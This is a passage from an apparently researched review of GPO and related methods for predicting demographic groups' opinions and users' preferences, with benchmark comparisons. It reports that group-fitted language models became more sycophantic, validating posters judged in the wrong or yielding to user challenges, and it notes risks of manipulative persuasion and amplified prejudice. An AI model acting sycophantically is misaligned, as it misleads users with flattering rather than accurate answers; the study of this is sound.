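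GPO had seen other groups' answers to the test questions, while the fine-tuned models had seen all 22 groups but none of the test questions. The fine-tuned models still came within a few hundredths of GPO, which is a strong result on new questions and suggests that GPO's score depends a good deal on having seen other groups' answers to them.

Suh and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B on groups that were missing from its training data, such as age groups, using questions that were also new. Fine-tuning closed an average of 43% of the gap between prompting error and resampling noise for the new groups, compared with 47% for the 22 familiar ones. It closed less of the gap for some groups, including Orthodox Christians (30%) and people whose race was recorded as "other" (28%).

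The fine-tuned models needed a lot of data. With a random quarter of the training set, or about 18,000 distributions, three of them achieved 72 to 78% of the full improvement. Even that quarter is four times what GPO used in its smallest OpinionQA set-up. But only a fine-tuned model can make a prediction for a named group that nobody has polled. GPO suits a group that has answered a few questions but has no description a language model would recognise, such as the customers of a particular shop.

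*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) gives some reason for caution about fine-tuning. It compares several methods, including the one from Suh and colleagues, with a simple baseline taken from the training data. The existing fine-tuning methods beat prompting, but their estimates typically stayed close to that baseline. There is a similar concern that GPO's predictions may stay close to the average of the other groups.

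Gains on new questions also vary by subject. In Suh and colleagues' tests of Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning cut the distance from 0.159 to 0.053 on the survey about trust in science, but only from 0.191 to 0.145 on the one about guns. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 70% of the questions in the full OpinionQA dataset, without separating groups. The average distance across the dataset was 0.22 before fine-tuning. Afterward, it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on unseen ones. On topics left out of training, the benefit depended on how closely they related to the training topics. If GPO's context examples work the same way, a pollster with room for only 15 questions should spread them over the subjects they want to predict.

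## What multiple-choice survey data leave untested

All the GPO results so far concern questions with a few fixed answers. Zhao and colleagues chose this format for practical reasons. The datasets already exist, every respondent picks from the same options, and a program can compare the predicted share for each answer with the actual one. Scoring open-ended tasks such as creative writing often means paying people to rate the replies, and their ratings are noisier. Earlier studies had also used these surveys to show how poorly language models represent some groups, so the surveys were an obvious place to test a remedy.

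### Limits that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge

GPO's context examples and the answers it is scored on come from the same surveys, so if a survey misses part of a group, GPO can score well and still be wrong about the group as a whole.

All the data are in English. This matters most for the 14 countries, since people in Japan or Brazil presumably answered in their own language, while GPO used only the English wording. A developer serving Japanese users would need GPO to work on Japanese text. Zhao and colleagues warn that the choice of language could affect the scores significantly, but they didn't test other languages.

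Language models can also write much longer and more varied answers than a survey allows. On the surveys, GPO was trained on other groups' answers to the same questions. A chatbot's reply is usually new, so GPO would have to predict preferences for text that nobody has reacted to yet. People may also like a reply for its length, tone or layout, which don't matter when they answer a survey question about gun laws.

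Fitting a group more closely could also make a language model less helpful or less harmless, or amplify biased output. The survey tests can't detect this because they don't include chatbot replies. GPO gets a higher alignment score for reproducing a prejudice accurately. If 40% of a group holds a hostile view of some minority, the best prediction is 40%. A pollster wants that accuracy, but a chatbot that chose its replies by the same numbers would favour hostile views wherever they were popular.

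In their ethics statement, Zhao and colleagues warn that someone could use replies tailored to a group to persuade its members to do something unethical, or to show them how. They also point out that harmful preferences can enter through the training groups as well as the test group. A new group could therefore get replies that reflect a prejudice its own members don't share. They call for research on fitting models to groups without amplifying harmful output, but don't propose a method.

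Zhao and coauthors also suggest starting GPO from a pretrained language model instead of training its small network from scratch. This might give GPO the general knowledge it lacks, which could help with unusual cases and perhaps with group descriptions. GPO would probably also require more compute to train.

### From answer shares to chatbot replies

Zhao and colleagues propose extending GPO to long answers by using feedback on whole answers in place of the share of respondents choosing each option. The feedback could be pairwise comparisons or ratings.

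With pairwise feedback, each context example contains two replies to the same prompt and records which one the group preferred. GPO learns to predict the winner of new pairs. The developer then has the language model write $n$ replies, runs every pair through GPO, and keeps the reply with the highest win rate. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 16 replies require 120 comparisons.

With ratings, each example contains one reply and its score, for instance on a scale from 1 to 7. GPO predicts a score for each new reply, and the developer keeps the reply with the highest predicted score. Choosing among 16 replies takes only 16 predictions, but this method relies on people using the scale consistently.

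GPO can only choose from what the language model has written. If all 16 of the model's replies take the same side of an issue, a group that leans the other way gets no reply it agrees with. This could happen often, because some models strongly favour a single answer to a survey question.

Alternatively, Zhao and colleagues suggest training the language model itself to write higher-scoring replies, using GPO's scores as the reward in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The developer would then not need to run GPO for every reply, but would need a separate training run for each group, which GPO avoids in the survey tests.

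Zhao and colleagues tested none of these versions. They leave that to future work, along with how to represent a group's feedback and how to score the results.

### Later tests on choices between replies

Michael Ryan and colleagues later tried the pairwise version of GPO on individuals instead of groups, as a baseline in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They used real choices from two sources. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare replies from two anonymous models and pick the better one. In PRISM, participants from many countries talked with several models, often about values and controversial subjects, and rated the replies from 1 to 100. Ryan and colleagues converted these ratings into pairs.

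They kept only users with at least five pairs, only prompts that seemed to leave room for personal taste, and only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. This left 131 Arena users, with a median of 7 pairs each, and 723 PRISM users, with a median of 22. They then adapted GPO to the task. A Llama model embedded each prompt together with both replies, and GPO predicted which reply the user had preferred.

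Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, ran GPO again on the same benchmark. The table shows how often GPO picked the reply the user had chosen. It also includes, for comparison, an ordinary reward model, a language model fine-tuned to predict what people prefer in general, with no information about the individual user.

| Study | Language model | GPO, Arena | Ordinary reward model, Arena | GPO, PRISM | Ordinary reward model, PRISM |
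|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthesizeMe* | Llama 3.2 3B | 53.9% | 69.0% | 55.3% | 61.7% |
| *SynthesizeMe* | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 68.3% | 56.5% | 64.3% |
| *SynthesizeMe* | Llama 3.3 70B | 58.1% | 71.5% | 55.7% | 63.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.9% | 67.2% | 57.3% | 63.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 58.5% | 71.1% | 59.2% | 63.4% |

In Ryan's tests, GPO was right 54 to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±4 percentage points on Arena and ±1.2 on PRISM, so GPO's lowest Arena score could be chance, but its PRISM scores are clearly better than guessing.

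The ordinary reward model beat GPO by 9 to 15 points on Arena and 4 to 8 on PRISM, but it had far more training data. Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered datasets, about 23,000 pairs from Arena and 44,000 from PRISM. GPO apparently learned only from the training users who passed the filters, 23 on Arena and 280 on PRISM. At about ten pairs per person, the 23 Arena users supply about 230 choices, compared with thousands of answer distributions in the OpinionQA tests.

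GPO did about as well as VPL and PAL, two other methods that adapt to a user from a few choices, which scored between 54 and 61% across the two studies. P-GenRM, which Zhang and colleagues developed, writes a description of the user's tastes and a scoring guide before it judges the replies. It did much better, reaching about 73% on Arena and 65 to 66% on PRISM. But these scores are only 2 to 5 points above the ordinary reward model's, so most of what these methods can predict seems to be taste that users share.

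These low scores don't mean that the survey results failed to replicate. Accuracy can't be compared with the alignment score, which gives credit for nearly right predictions. In the most similar original test, which was on individuals, GPO's accuracy was also about 60% at best. Both sets of low scores also come from other teams' adaptations of GPO, although Ryan and colleagues did tune its network size.

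In the surveys, GPO could learn from other people's answers to the same questions. Arena and PRISM users mostly wrote their own prompts, so GPO could not learn how other people had reacted to the same replies. If its survey scores depend heavily on having that information, it should struggle on Arena and PRISM. The small amount of training data could also explain why it struggled, so a better test would train GPO on thousands of users.

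*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports higher accuracies for GPO with Llama-3.1-8B, at 58.8% on arts and entertainment, 66.5% on lifestyle and personal development, and 67.6% on society and culture. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both replies in each pair, one to satisfy a list of what the user wanted and one to avoid it, and human annotators then checked them, so the pairs don't record people's choices. The benchmark has only one question per user, so GPO had no context examples from the person it was predicting and had to rely on what it had learned about other people's preferences from Chatbot Arena data.

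GPO can beat chance in this test without any information about the user, because the lists partly describe what makes any reply good, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The rejected replies were also somewhat worse in general. On society and culture, annotators rated their helpfulness 4.30 out of 5, compared with 4.97 for the chosen ones. Gemini-3-Flash scored 72 to 76% as a judge with no information about the users. GPO's higher scores here are therefore weak evidence of how well it adapts to a person.

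The same study suggests that a reward model's accuracy on pairs may not predict how well it chooses the best of $n$ replies. Ma and colleagues had six reward models, not including GPO, each pick the best of 16 replies, and another language model scored the picks against the users' lists. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest accuracy on pairs, but its picks scored second highest. Even if GPO became good at predicting the winner of a pair, someone would still have to check the replies it selects.

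None of these studies tested GPO on groups. That would require many members of each group to judge the same replies, so that GPO could predict what share of the group prefers each reply.

### Side effects of fitting a group

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured whether fitting a language model to a demographic group makes it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. (The first author is Haokai Zhao of the University of New South Wales, not Siyan Zhao.) This was one of the side effects that worried GPO's developers. The paper mentions GPO as related work but did not test it.

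They fitted four models, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, to 13 American groups defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. The opinions came from OpinionQA, but the researchers used a language model to rewrite each survey question as a message to a chatbot and to write replies arguing for each possible answer. For each group, the preferred reply was one that argued for the group's most common answer.

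Haokai Zhao and colleagues then compared three methods: naming the group in the prompt, fine-tuning on the preferred replies, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred reply over a rejected one. DPO matched the groups best. On 265 new questions, it raised the average rate at which a model favoured its group's most common answer from 37.5% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 38.0% to 48.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

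To measure sycophancy, the researchers had the models respond to 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong. A language model rated how much each reply validated the poster, accepted the poster's account and avoided a plain verdict. The researchers also asked the models roughly 2,000 factual questions and measured how their accuracy changed when a user stated a belief or questioned their answer. None of the test prompts named a demographic group.

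On some measures of sycophancy, the effect of DPO depended on the target group. After DPO, three of the four models fitted to Democrats validated the authors more, while all four fitted to Republicans validated them less. A check that scored 600 replies five times found a gap of 0.26 to 0.34 points between the two parties on a five-point scale. The target group accounted for 43.9% of the variation in how much validation changed, compared with 18.1% when the researchers shuffled the group labels. Two measures of giving in to a user's challenge also depended on the group, while the other four showed no clear link.

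Changes in opposite directions often cancelled out, so across all 156 combinations of model, group and method, the average size of the changes was twice what a single combined score would show. Ordinary fine-tuning made the models more direct in all 52 cases, by more than one point out of five, while DPO changed their style much less.

Some of this may reflect opinion rather than flattery. One post came from a man who had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital, and then had a dispute with his supervisor over his lunch break. A model fitted to Democrats excused him and suggested the employer might be at fault, while the same model fitted to Republicans pointed to workplace rules. The most similar question in the training data asked whether people had cut their working hours for their family. A model that has learned a group's views on work and family will judge the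 man differently, even if it is no more prone to flattery. Haokai Zhao and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They also trained each model only once per group and method, and had no comparison with randomly formed groups, so they can't separate the effect of a group's opinions from other properties of its data.

The study supports the concern that fitting a model to a group can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks, though the changes aren't always for the worse. Whether the same would happen with GPO depends on how a developer uses it. Training with PPO would change the language model's parameters, as DPO does. Choosing the best of $n$ replies would leave them unchanged, but if GPO predicted that a group likes validation, this method would still favour the most validating replies. Running the same sycophancy tests on replies selected using GPO would show how large that effect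 is.
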